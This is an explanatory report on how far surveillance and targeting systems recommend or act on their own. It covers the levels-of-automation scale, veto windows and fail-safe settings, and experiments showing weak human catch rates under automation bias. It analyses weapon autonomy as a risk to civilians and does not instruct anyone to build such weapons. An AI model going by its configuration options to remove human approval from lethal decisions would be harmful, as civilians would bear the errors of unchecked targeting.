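# Systems that recommend and systems that act: the degree of autonomy in surveillance and targeting

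## What is the difference between a system that recommends and one that acts?

Armed forces, police and border agencies use software to search camera feeds, radar, phone records and databases for people and objects of interest. Some of these systems produce information or advice, and a person decides what to do. Others also carry out the action, such as firing a weapon or locking a gate, without a person approving that specific step. The two differ in their degree of autonomy, which is how much of the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting the machine does without a person's consent.

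In an imagined case, a drone's camera films a farmer at dusk with a length of irrigation pipe on his shoulder, and image-recognition software classifies him as a fighter carrying a rocket launcher. If the system only recommends, the classification appears on an analyst's screen. The analyst can replay the footage, compare it with other intelligence, ask a colleague, or wait until the man puts the pipe down. The farmer is harmed only if the analyst accepts the classification and someone then attacks. If the system acts, the same software runs on a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its operators have set it to attack anyone carrying a launcher, so when the software makes the same mistake, the munition dives at the farmer before anyone has looked at the footage.

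### The two kinds of system

In this report, a decision support system is software that uses AI to describe, predict or recommend and leaves the action to a person. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain these three functions in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Software describes when it filters a large amount of material and flags the relevant part, such as the ten minutes of drone footage that show a vehicle. It predicts when it forecasts, for instance, where enemy troops will move. It recommends when it nominates a target or proposes a course of action. A system may do one or more of these things. Decision support is old, and earlier systems ran on logical rules that experts wrote by hand. Machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in data from many sources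 at once, revived the debate.

People have less chance to catch a system's errors when it recommends actions than when it only describes what it finds. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023), written for the Asser Institute in The Hague, reports on a 2023 panel at which Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales gave the example of software that picks out objects in satellite images. People further along the chain receive that information and can catch the errors. Pavlin said that much less of this human buffer is left when a machine selects actions.

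An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Engaging a target means using force against it. The United States Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both use definitions close to this one (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) quotes a more detailed ICRC definition, in which selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes neutralising, damaging or destroying it.

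None of this requires AI. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against missiles, entered service with the US Navy in 1980. It searches, detects, evaluates the threat, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input during the engagement. According to Sari, more than twenty other states have adopted it. Blanchard and Bruun note that some classifications even include landmines, since a mine also "selects" whoever steps on it. PACE's narrower classification excludes automatic systems that only follow a programmed process. The present worry is mostly about weapons that do use AI, because machine learning may let them work among civilians and against individual people, whereas a Phalanx mostly faces missiles over open water.

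Every such weapon needs a target profile, the stored description or sensor pattern that the machine matches in order to identify a target. People normally supply it. In the farmer's case, the profile was something like "person with launcher", and the pipe matched it closely enough.

### Where each works in the targeting cycle

Armed forces plan attacks through a targeting cycle, which different doctrines divide into different phases. NATO's cycle for preplanned attacks has six phases, and Blanchard and Bruun condense several doctrines' versions into four.

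1. Commanders set the aims. AI support for this is still more an aspiration than a practice, though wargaming software may influence the aims indirectly.
2. Staff find targets, put them on lists and choose the means of attack. Much of the reported use of decision support falls here. Software may compare a person's daily movements with those of suspected fighters and nominate him on the strength of the resemblance. It may also estimate the likely harm to civilians, and one American start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps to choose a munition.
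3. Forces carry out the attack. Decision support can keep track of where a target is, or point out which weapon is available. An autonomous weapon does its identifying, selecting and engaging in this phase and in no other.
4. Staff assess the result, and software can help them to estimate the damage.

The phases overlap in practice and feed back into one another. Force is used in the third phase, but the decision to use it can begin well before. In the farmer's case, it might have begun days earlier, when a program found that his phone had been near suspects' phones and added him to a list.

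Sari describes target selection as a process in which people apply one criterion after another to a large pool of candidates until they approve a few for attack. An autonomous weapon enters near the end of this process. Its onboard sensors and processors are far weaker than those at a headquarters, and Sari expects that for the foreseeable future it will do little more to select targets than match what it finds against a profile. People or other systems do the earlier selecting. One attack can therefore easily use both kinds of system, with decision support helping to determine what counts as a target and an autonomous weapon searching for one.

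### General decisions and particular ones

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish the two systems by the kind of decision each is involved in. An autonomous weapon carries out a general decision that people made in advance about what type of target it may attack, and perhaps where and for how long. The weapon then selects the individual target. It may therefore attack a farmer whom nobody specifically decided to attack, because someone decided to attack people who appear to a certain sensor to be carrying launchers.

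A decision support system influences individual decisions, but people still make them. An analyst or commander decides what to do about a particular farmer based on what the software shows. If it ranks the farmer third on a list of two hundred, he gets attention that the man ranked 150th does not.

There is a dispute about how much of the "selection" an autonomous weapon does itself. Sari points out that if selecting a target includes choosing the category, then no existing weapon selects its targets entirely on its own, because people chose the category. States have had to deal with this question in Geneva, where a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025),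 stipulates that a weapon does not fall outside the definition merely because a human operator set the parameters of the target. That seems sensible, because otherwise hardly any weapon would qualify, and the farmer's munition would count as human-controlled because someone had entered "launcher" as the target.

Militaries want the two technologies for different reasons. An autonomous weapon can keep working when the enemy jams the radio link or when an attack arrives faster than a crew can react. Militaries want decision support because sensors now deliver far more data than analysts can read.

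### Direct and indirect paths to harm

A system that recommends and one that acts can use the same unreliable software and make the same mistakes. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the difference is in how a mistake leads to injury. In an autonomous weapon, a false identification leads directly to an attack unless something prevents it. With decision support, a person must first accept the output as true and then act on it.

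Designers and commanders have different ways of dealing with errors in the two kinds of system. They can limit an autonomous weapon's target types, duration and area before launch, or give an operator the means to stop it in flight. With decision support, they need to protect the user's ability to challenge, correct or ignore the machine's output. This is harder to engineer than a geographical limit because it depends on time, training, access to other information and the habits of the organisation. People also show automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for themselves.

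Support software lets staff process more targets in a day, which is one of the main reasons for buying it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that more attacks may then follow in quick succession, or happen before anyone has discovered that civilians are present. A system that only recommends can therefore still contribute to a great deal of harm if people act on enough of its recommendations.

### In, on and out of the loop

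Three stock phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop an action. With a human out of the loop, no one can intervene in time. The loitering munition could work in any of these ways: it could send back the picture of the farmer and wait for someone to press a button, signal that it will dive in ten seconds unless its operator aborts, or have no radio link.

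A weapon with a human on the loop is still an autonomous weapon because it can fire without its operator, even though the operator can override it. Decision support keeps a human in the loop by definition, and so does a weapon that fires only when its operator presses a button. Engineers have developed scales of automation that make finer distinctions than these phrases do.

Phrases such as "in the loop" describe a person's position in the process but not what that person can do there. A user is in the loop whether they have twenty seconds to decide or five hours. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law on the panel that Woodcock reported, observed that a user with one hour works with a support system quite differently from a user with five.

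Time matters because applying the law takes judgement. International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, applies to attacks with either kind of system, and three of its principles are relevant here. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell fighters and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to take feasible steps to spare civilians.

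A match on a screen does not satisfy any of these by itself. Neil Davison, of the ICRC's legal division, told the same panel that software that detects a weapon in someone's hands does not determine whether attacking that person at that moment would be lawful. With decision support, a person can still make that judgement after seeing the match. The users of an autonomous weapon make it before they activate the weapon, and have to rely on it still being correct when the weapon detects something.

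### How the line blurs

A system that recommends and one that acts are often the same product in different settings. The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, uses the same radar and missiles in two modes. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target, and a human operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's function can depend more on its configuration, the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) and operational command than on anything intrinsic to the machine.

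The distinction also depends on whether the software is connected to a weapon. Software that lists targets on an office laptop is plainly decision support. Some experimental projects connect such software to fire control, so that it automatically aims a weapon at the target. The user then only has to pull the trigger, and a small change to the software would remove that step.

The distinction can also blur without any technical change. If operators approve every recommendation, because they are in a hurry or have come to trust the system, the software works as what Blanchard and Bruun call a "de facto" autonomous weapon. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) object to the common picture of decision support as a harmless aid. They argue from the Israeli military's reported practice since October 2023 that such systems now play a part in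 identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement.

If context determines whether a system recommends or acts, the distinction is hard to define in law. The Geneva group took a different approach in its final report, which it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems and, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood the characterisation. According to the automatic transcript that the United Nations published, the test is what a system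 is capable of doing, regardless of its designers' purpose or its primary function.

Read literally, the characterisation would then cover a Patriot even while its crew runs it by hand, because it can fire automatically. It would not cover a program that only produces lists, even if its users approve them mechanically. The chair also distinguished a particular group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as one enemy formation, from a class of targets within which the system picks out the objects. A capability test has the advantage that an inspector can apply it to a piece of equipment without knowing how tired its operators will be, but their tiredness may matter more to the farmer.

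People disagree about how much it matters whether a system recommends or acts. Many regard human approval as the decisive safeguard, while others hold that it often changes little. Suppose software wrongly marks a hundred civilians as fighters. If analysts reject ninety-five of the marks, five people remain in danger, and connecting the software straight to a weapon would have been a disaster. If they reject only five, ninety-five people remain in danger, and the approval step has put a person's name on each decision but made almost no difference to the outcome.

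## How is the degree of autonomy described and set?

Engineers had finer terms than "in the loop" and "on the loop" long before the debate over AI weapons. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how a remote operator and a computer could share control of an undersea vehicle and its mechanical arms for jobs such as searching for and recovering objects. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people at the time thought of a system as either automated or not, and Sheridan and Verplank proposed a series of levels to counter that idea.

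### The ten levels

The scale usually appears in a later wording, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases that wording, and the last column adds what happens if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person makes every decision and takes every action | No action |
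| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| | *Recommending turns into acting here* | |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
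| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer's own rules call for it | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, without regard to the person | The action goes ahead |

A system goes from recommending to acting between levels 5 and 6. At level 5, the computer may do all the physical work, but only after a person approves. A loitering munition at this level, for example, steers itself into the target once its operator presses a button. At level 6, it can do so without the button press.

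Levels 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop, and level 6 puts one on the loop. How to class level 7 depends on the task. If the software steers a surveillance camera, a report after the fact leaves the operator plenty of time to steer it back. If it sets off an explosion, the report comes too late to protect the first victims, though the operator may still prevent a second explosion. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. This still matters, because an operator who never hears of a mistake will not know to switch the weapon off.

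The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI products, uses a coarser scale with four categories: human control, in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. Assessors choose the desired category based on the product's objectives, and specify when users can intervene and which decisions they take part in.

### Consent by approval and consent by silence

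At level 5 the machine acts only if the operator approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless she vetoes, so her silence counts as consent. She may be silent because she has studied the picture and agrees with the machine's recommendation, but she may also be asleep, busy with another alert, or cut off by a jammed radio link. The machine can't distinguish these cases because it receives no signal in any of them. If she is asleep, busy or cut off, the action therefore stops at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

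The two arrangements also involve different kinds of trust. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), a paper on how much a machine should reveal to its user, notes that automated decisions depend on a person complying with a proposal, while automated actions depend on a person relying on what the machine is already doing. Someone who complies too readily approves bad suggestions, while someone who relies too readily stops watching. The second failure is harder for a supervisor to detect, because a log without vetoes looks the same whether the operator checked every case or none.

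### Four functions instead of one number

A single level of automation covers a lot of different work, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different extent, from not at all to completely. The ten levels mainly describe the third function, choosing what to do. The model was meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far, on the understanding that automation changes people's work and does not simply reduce it.

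An intelligence centre can have highly automated analysis while leaving all action to people. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radar, acoustic detectors and social media. Its models detect and track vehicles, and the company says the system can alert users whenever conditions they have defined are met. This kind of analysis produces marks on a map, which need not be connected to a launcher. An officer can read them and order an attack by telephone, or ignore them. Other software only describes the situation, such as a system in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) that merges sensor data into one shared picture for commanders.

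A landmine has the opposite profile. It gathers one piece of information (pressure), does almost no analysis, and acts completely automatically, which shows that a system can be highly autonomous in action without being sophisticated.

There is a practical reason to automate the early functions more than the late ones. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* reports that aids to gathering and analysing information can improve on unaided human performance even when they are right only 70% of the time. The benefit of automating choice and action depends more on whether people's trust matches the machine's reliability. This difference arises because an analyst can discard a wrong mark on a map, but nobody can undo a launcher's mistaken shot. The 70% figure comes from general research on people and machines, and it would be reckless to treat it as a standard for target lists.

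Even when a person takes the action manually, software may control some of the steps that lead up to it. If software narrows ten thousand vehicles to three, an officer can choose freely among the three, but she makes no decision about the other 9,997 unless she looks for them.

Mica Endsley, a researcher on human performance and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, uses a similar grid. Her slides, *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, list functions such as data fusion, object recognition, guidance and targeting, and place each on a scale from fully manual to fully autonomous. The level for a task can also shift as needs change.

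### What designers and commanders can set

Designers and commanders determine a weapon's degree of autonomy through specific choices, not by selecting a level from 1 to 10.

1. They decide how many options the user sees, and in what order. A full list corresponds to level 2, a shortlist to level 3 and a single suggestion to level 4. Wood and colleagues warn that framing effects, the influence of presentation on choice, may undermine users' judgement. A list that begins with the most certain identification and one that begins with the lowest expected civilian harm can contain the same names, but an officer who works from the top until the shift ends will approve different ones.
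2. They set the confidence threshold, the score that an identification must reach before the system shows it or acts on it. A low threshold produces more false alarms, and a high one misses more real targets. In a system that acts, the threshold takes over much of the decision to fire. In one that recommends, it determines what the reviewer never sees. A score of 0.9 also need not mean that nine identifications in ten are right, unless someone has checked this in similar conditions.
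3. They decide whether silence means consent or refusal.
4. If silence means consent, they set the veto window, the time a person has to stop the action. Suppose that checking one alert takes 20 seconds and the window is 60 seconds. One operator can then check three alerts that arrive together. If five arrive, two attacks go ahead without anyone having looked.
5. They decide what happens when the radio link fails. The weapon may return to base, circle and wait, finish an attack that a person has already approved, or look for targets by itself.
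6. They limit the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. These limits work even if nobody is watching. A munition that explodes on its first target can make one mistake, whereas a gun with two hundred rounds can repeat the same mistake until someone notices. A cap on the number of engagements forces the machine to come back to a person.
7. They decide who may change any of this, and when. A Patriot crew can switch between manual and automatic fire, but orders may reserve the switch for a more senior officer, and a manufacturer can leave it out altogether.

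The rule for what a system does when it loses contact with its operator can change its degree of autonomy in the middle of an attack. The US Defense Science Board, in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), listed automatic return to base among the proven functions that American forces underused. Wood and colleagues discuss a more aggressive response, "last mile targeting", in which AI guides a weapon through the final approach after the link is lost. If the operator had already chosen a particular tank and the software keeps following it, a person still selected the target. But if the tank drives behind a bus and the software locks on to whatever comes out on the other side, the software has made a selection of its own. An enemy can cut the link on purpose by jamming it, and so has some influence over the weapon's degree of autonomy.

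Wood and colleagues note that whether the use of a system is permissible usually depends far more on the context and the limits on its use than on the system itself.

### One fence at five levels

A hypothetical ammunition depot has a camera on its perimeter fence, an armed drone (the interceptor) on its roof and one guard on duty. At three in the morning, forty things are moving near the fence, including foxes, branches, a tractor and a man. The man may be a saboteur or a mechanic who has come back for his phone. The table shows how the same equipment would operate at levels 3 to 7 of the scale.

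| Level | Who selects the target | Who consents to the attack | What a missed message causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. The software shows three of the forty objects | The guard, from the three | The guard, who launches the drone himself | No attack |
| 4. The software marks the man and suggests interception | The software proposes and the guard decides | The guard, who launches the drone himself | No attack |
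| 5. The software readies the drone and asks for approval | The software, subject to the guard's approval | The guard, by pressing a button | No attack, and the drone stays on the roof |
| 6. The software announces a launch in 30 seconds | The software, subject to the guard's veto | The guard, by silence | An attack, whoever the man is |
| 7. The software launches the drone and then reports | The software | Whoever switched this mode on | The attack has already happened, but the guard does not stop a second one or send help |

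From level 3 to level 5, the guard's job shrinks from searching to confirming, but a missed message still leaves the mechanic safe and lets a saboteur in. Between levels 5 and 6, the guard's screen may hardly change. It shows the same man in the same box, but the button now reads "cancel" instead of "approve" and has a timer beside it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much that button matters. Suppose that over a few years the software identifies 100 people as intruders. Saboteurs are rare, so only two of the 100 are saboteurs and the other 98 are harmless. Suppose also that the guard misses one message in ten but always judges correctly when he sees one, which is optimistic. At level 5 the drone attacks no harmless people, but the chance that at least one saboteur gets in is roughly one in five. At level 6 no saboteur gets in, but the drone attacks about ten harmless people, and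 at level 7 it attacks all 98.

The figures change if nearly everything the software picks out is hostile. Suppose the depot is under rocket fire, and of 100 objects the software picks out in the sky for the interceptor to shoot at, 98 are rockets and two are friendly aircraft. The same guard at level 5 lets about ten rockets through. At level 6 the interceptor fires at all the rockets, and there is about a one-in-five chance that it also fires at a friendly aircraft. This is why a veto can be sensible for defending a ship against missiles but terrible for guarding a fence that mechanics walk past. The better default depends on how often the software's identifications are right in that place and on how bad each kind of mistake is.

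Messages to the drone can also go missing. At level 6, the guard may press "cancel" while a jammer is blocking the signal. The designer can address this by having the drone abort whenever it stops receiving a regular signal from the base. This makes the mechanic safer, but it also lets a saboteur with a jammer disable the drone.

### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" that the Defense Department had paid for and concluded that they were of little help in design. The board thought the armed services had misread Sheridan's scale by taking autonomy to mean handing a complete task to a computer, assuming that a vehicle operates at one level throughout, and treating the levels as steps of increasing difficulty to be achieved in order.

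The Board's main argument was that a mission consists of many functions, some sequential and some simultaneous, and that people and computers can share each of them differently from one moment to the next. A drone may take off and follow its route by itself while one person points the camera and another decides about weapons, so no single level of autonomy describes the whole drone. The Board proposed that designers instead consider who is using the system (from the pilot of one vehicle to the commander of a whole mission), the phase of the mission, and what they lose by automating a function. For instance, software that follows a plan very efficiently may fail to detect that the plan no longer fits the situation.

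The Board also held that planning by levels focuses designers on the computer rather than on how the computer and its operator work together, which leaves gaps that additional staff have to fill. It gave a separate example of how new capabilities can create work for people. As the Predator drone collected more data, the number of analysts needed to sort through it rose by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.

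The Board wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy, and it objected to levels partly because they feed fears of "unbounded autonomy". It replied to those fears that people supervise all systems to some degree, so no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. This is true but not very reassuring, because a supervisor can learn what a system has done only after it acts, as the supervisor of the depot's drone does with the mechanic at level 7.

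*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) extends the Board's argument. It distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage a task without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Early Mars rovers were a case of under-reliance. Because a failure would have been so costly, NASA let them do less by themselves than they could and had a large team of engineers direct them in detail. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. A clear case is a munition that attacks without approval but cannot tell a pipe from a rocket launcher. On the ten-level scale, it would be at the same level as a munition that makes the distinction perfectly.

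They also object that it is not always clear which of two actions counts as the higher level, that levels lump together reasoning, deciding and acting as if they were the same kind of work, and that levels encourage designers to picture as a sequence what happens all at once. Newer scales still mix functions. Level 3 of the four-level scale in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) includes both acting and recommending, because software on the ground may deal with its own faults without human approval but must present plans for the whole mission to people and wait.

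Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale makes automation and human control look like opposites. He wants designers to seek a high degree of both. At the depot, software could track all forty objects by itself while the guard could replay the footage, redraw the protected area and recall the drone in flight. This works well if the guard has time to use those controls, but in a 30-second window he may not.

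Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the level of automation predicts how well people perform in complex work. They found that only four of the 18 experiments in an earlier review had used anyone other than students. They combined those four with their own study of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Routine performance had a strong negative correlation with the level of automation in one of the five studies, a strong positive one in another, and none in the other three. Five studies cannot establish that levels never matter, and in the nuclear study the level had a large effect on the operators' awareness of the situation. But these results would hardly help a designer choose between level 5 and level 6.

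Jamieson and Skraaning also cite airlines that wrote rigid levels of automation into their rules for pilots and later dropped those levels. Pilots can combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many ways, and the combinations do not fall into a single order from less to more automated.

The defenders' claims are fairly modest. David Kaber called levels "handy" and saw no reason to discard them before researchers had something better. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to his article, said that 65 years was a long time for a theory to be in its infancy. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet part of the criticism. Sheridan pointed out in his book that the 1978 report never meant the scale as a guide to design. He also took part in the exchange with Kaber,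 which EE World's *Researchers Challenge the Levels of Automation Framework in Automated Vehicles* summarises. There he doubted that dividing work between people and machines would ever become a science, and expected it to remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

The critics are right that a level does not describe a whole system or measure its quality. Calling a perimeter system "level 5" is nearly meaningless, since the camera, the tracking software and the drone may all operate at different levels. But the scale is still useful for comparing how two designs handle one function in one phase of a mission. If one supplier's drone is at level 5 for launching and another's is at level 6, the buyer knows that only the second will take off if the guard doesn't respond.

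## Does a human approval step catch the machine's errors?

The guard at the ammunition depot judged correctly whenever he looked at his screen. Real reviewers don't, so the protection that an approval step gives depends on its catch rate, the share of the machine's false identifications that the human reviewer rejects. A simple model connects the catch rate to the number of people whom the reviewer wrongly approves as targets:

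wrongful approvals = non-targets screened × false positive rate × (1 − catch rate)

The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the software wrongly marks as targets.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose an army's software screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters whom the army may lawfully attack. The software has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it finds 90 of the 100 fighters. It has a false positive rate of 1%, so it also nominates 99 of the 9,900 civilians. Despite this low rate, more than half of its 189 nominations are wrong, because civilians outnumber fighters 99 to 1.

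| People screened | Catch rate | False nominations | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | No review | 99 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 99 | 89 |
| 10,000 | 80% | 99 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 80% | 990 | 198 |

A rule that a human must approve every target is compatible with both the 20 and the 89, and nobody can tell from the rule which to expect.

In the last row the army screens ten times as many people, with the same proportion of fighters among them. Its reviewers still catch 80% of the machine's errors, but they wrongly approve 198 people, twice as many as the smaller operation would have wrongly attacked with no review. That catch rate can offset at most a fivefold increase in screening. The army now finds 900 fighters instead of 90, and each screened civilian is still safer than without review, but ten times as many civilians are exposed to the risk.

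The last row also assumes that the catch rate stays the same when reviewers have 1,890 nominations to check instead of 189. If they used to have ten minutes for each, the same staff now has one. If their catch rate fell to 50% as a result, they would wrongly approve 495 people.

To judge a reviewer, one needs to know both her catch rate and how often she rejects correct nominations. Someone who rejects eight nominations in ten without reading them has a catch rate of 80%, but also rejects 72 of the 90 correct nominations.

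When silence counts as consent, the catch rate also depends on how long the operator has to veto. If an air-defence system is about to fire at 30 radar tracks, and its only operator has 60 seconds to veto and needs 20 seconds per check, she can check three tracks. The system fires at the other 27 without any human judgement. If she picks the three at random and judges them all correctly, she catches only about 10% of the errors on average. She can do better by starting with the most doubtful tracks, provided the display shows which they are. If the system needed her approval instead, she could still approve all 30 within the minute by spending two seconds on each, and the log would record 30 human decisions.

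The model leaves out whatever the software fails to flag. A reviewer of nominated targets never sees the ten fighters the software missed, but those misses do civilians no harm. When the software is meant to warn of civilians near a target and misses a family in the basement, however, the reviewer gets no warning and may take that as a sign that the building is empty.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

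Automation bias includes two kinds of mistake. Psychologists call it an error of commission when someone follows a wrong prompt, and an error of omission when someone overlooks a problem because the machine gave no alert. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on both, in which 80 students acted as pilots. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, the students used a joystick to follow a moving circle on a screen while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer that announced events and recommended which button to press. These students knew that the computer, unlike the gauges, was not always right.

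Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test of students working with and without a computer. Across 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a false prompt for another six. Students with the computer missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the computer also followed about 65% of the false prompts, although they could have detected every one by checking the gauges. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

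The students with the computer still did better overall, because it was usually right. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. An organisation that looks only at average performance could therefore fail to notice that its people hardly ever correct the machine.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, though they later wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

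Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer and the gauges disagreed about which of two engines to turn off, and told them how reliable each source was. The students mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no general preference for the computer. She thinks people in the simulator followed false prompts because they had not checked the gauges, rather than because they had checked them and discounted the readings. If she is right, reviewers can weigh conflicting evidence quite sensibly once they see it, and the difficulty is getting them to look for it.

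### Experiments with military tasks

Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested a decision aid for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy wanted operators to be able to redirect in flight. They gave 64 engineering students a chart of missiles and targets and asked which missile to send to a target that had just appeared. Each student did this once with the computer's ranking of the three best missiles and once without, and the students were faster with the ranking. But half of the students received a briefing with intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong. These students gave significantly more wrong answers than those who saw a correct recommendation.

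The designers responded by changing the degree of autonomy for one step. In the next prototype, the software was to work out by itself which missiles could reach the target in time (level 7 on the ten-level scale) but give no advice on which of them to choose (level 1). This division is sensible because range and fuel can be calculated, while the best choice may depend on something that only the operator has heard.

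*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct. Among people who received AI advice, the probability of switching was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may make people more likely to follow its advice than none. But these figures include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they do not measure how often people caught the machine's errors.

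In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases where the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the system had been extensively tested as when they read that testing was still going on, while the comparison group made almost no distinction. The paper suggests military education and courses on AI as a possible cause, but it cannot separate their effects from other differences between the groups, such as who applies to West Point. The comparison group had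 also taken the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants to tell enemy combatants from civilians in images that left them uncertain, with advice from a robot. Participants reversed their identifications in response to the robot's disagreement, even though it disagreed at random and so gave them no information. A robot with a physical body had no more influence than one on a screen.

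### Experts and their catch rates

Most of the recent experiments come from medicine, where the reviewers are professionals and researchers can often establish the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%.

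In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatologists from 21 countries a language model that answers medical questions and cites sources. The doctors first answered alone, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers. Doctors corrected a mistake in 110 cases and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 23. When the doctor had been right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time.

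*EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI that assesses teaching videos, planted errors in the AI's output and asked experts to verify it. The experts caught 51% of the planted false positives and 44% of the planted errors overall. They also objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Few revised their own ratings even for the errors, which suggests that a person can notice a machine is wrong without doing much about it.

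These results would give very different outcomes if applied to the 99 false nominations in the model. The last column below is an illustration, since nobody in these experiments was selecting people for attack.

| Reviewers | Wrong advice resisted | Wrongful approvals out of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch's least experienced radiologists | 20% | 79 |
| Skitka's students in the simulator | 35% | 65 |
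| Dratsch's most experienced radiologists | 46% | 54 |
| Experts in *EduPanel* | 51% | 49 |
| Dermatologists tested by Chanda and colleagues | 65% | 35 |
| Young members of the public tested by Kahn and colleagues | 82% | 18 |
| West Point cadets tested by Kahn and colleagues | 92% | 8 |

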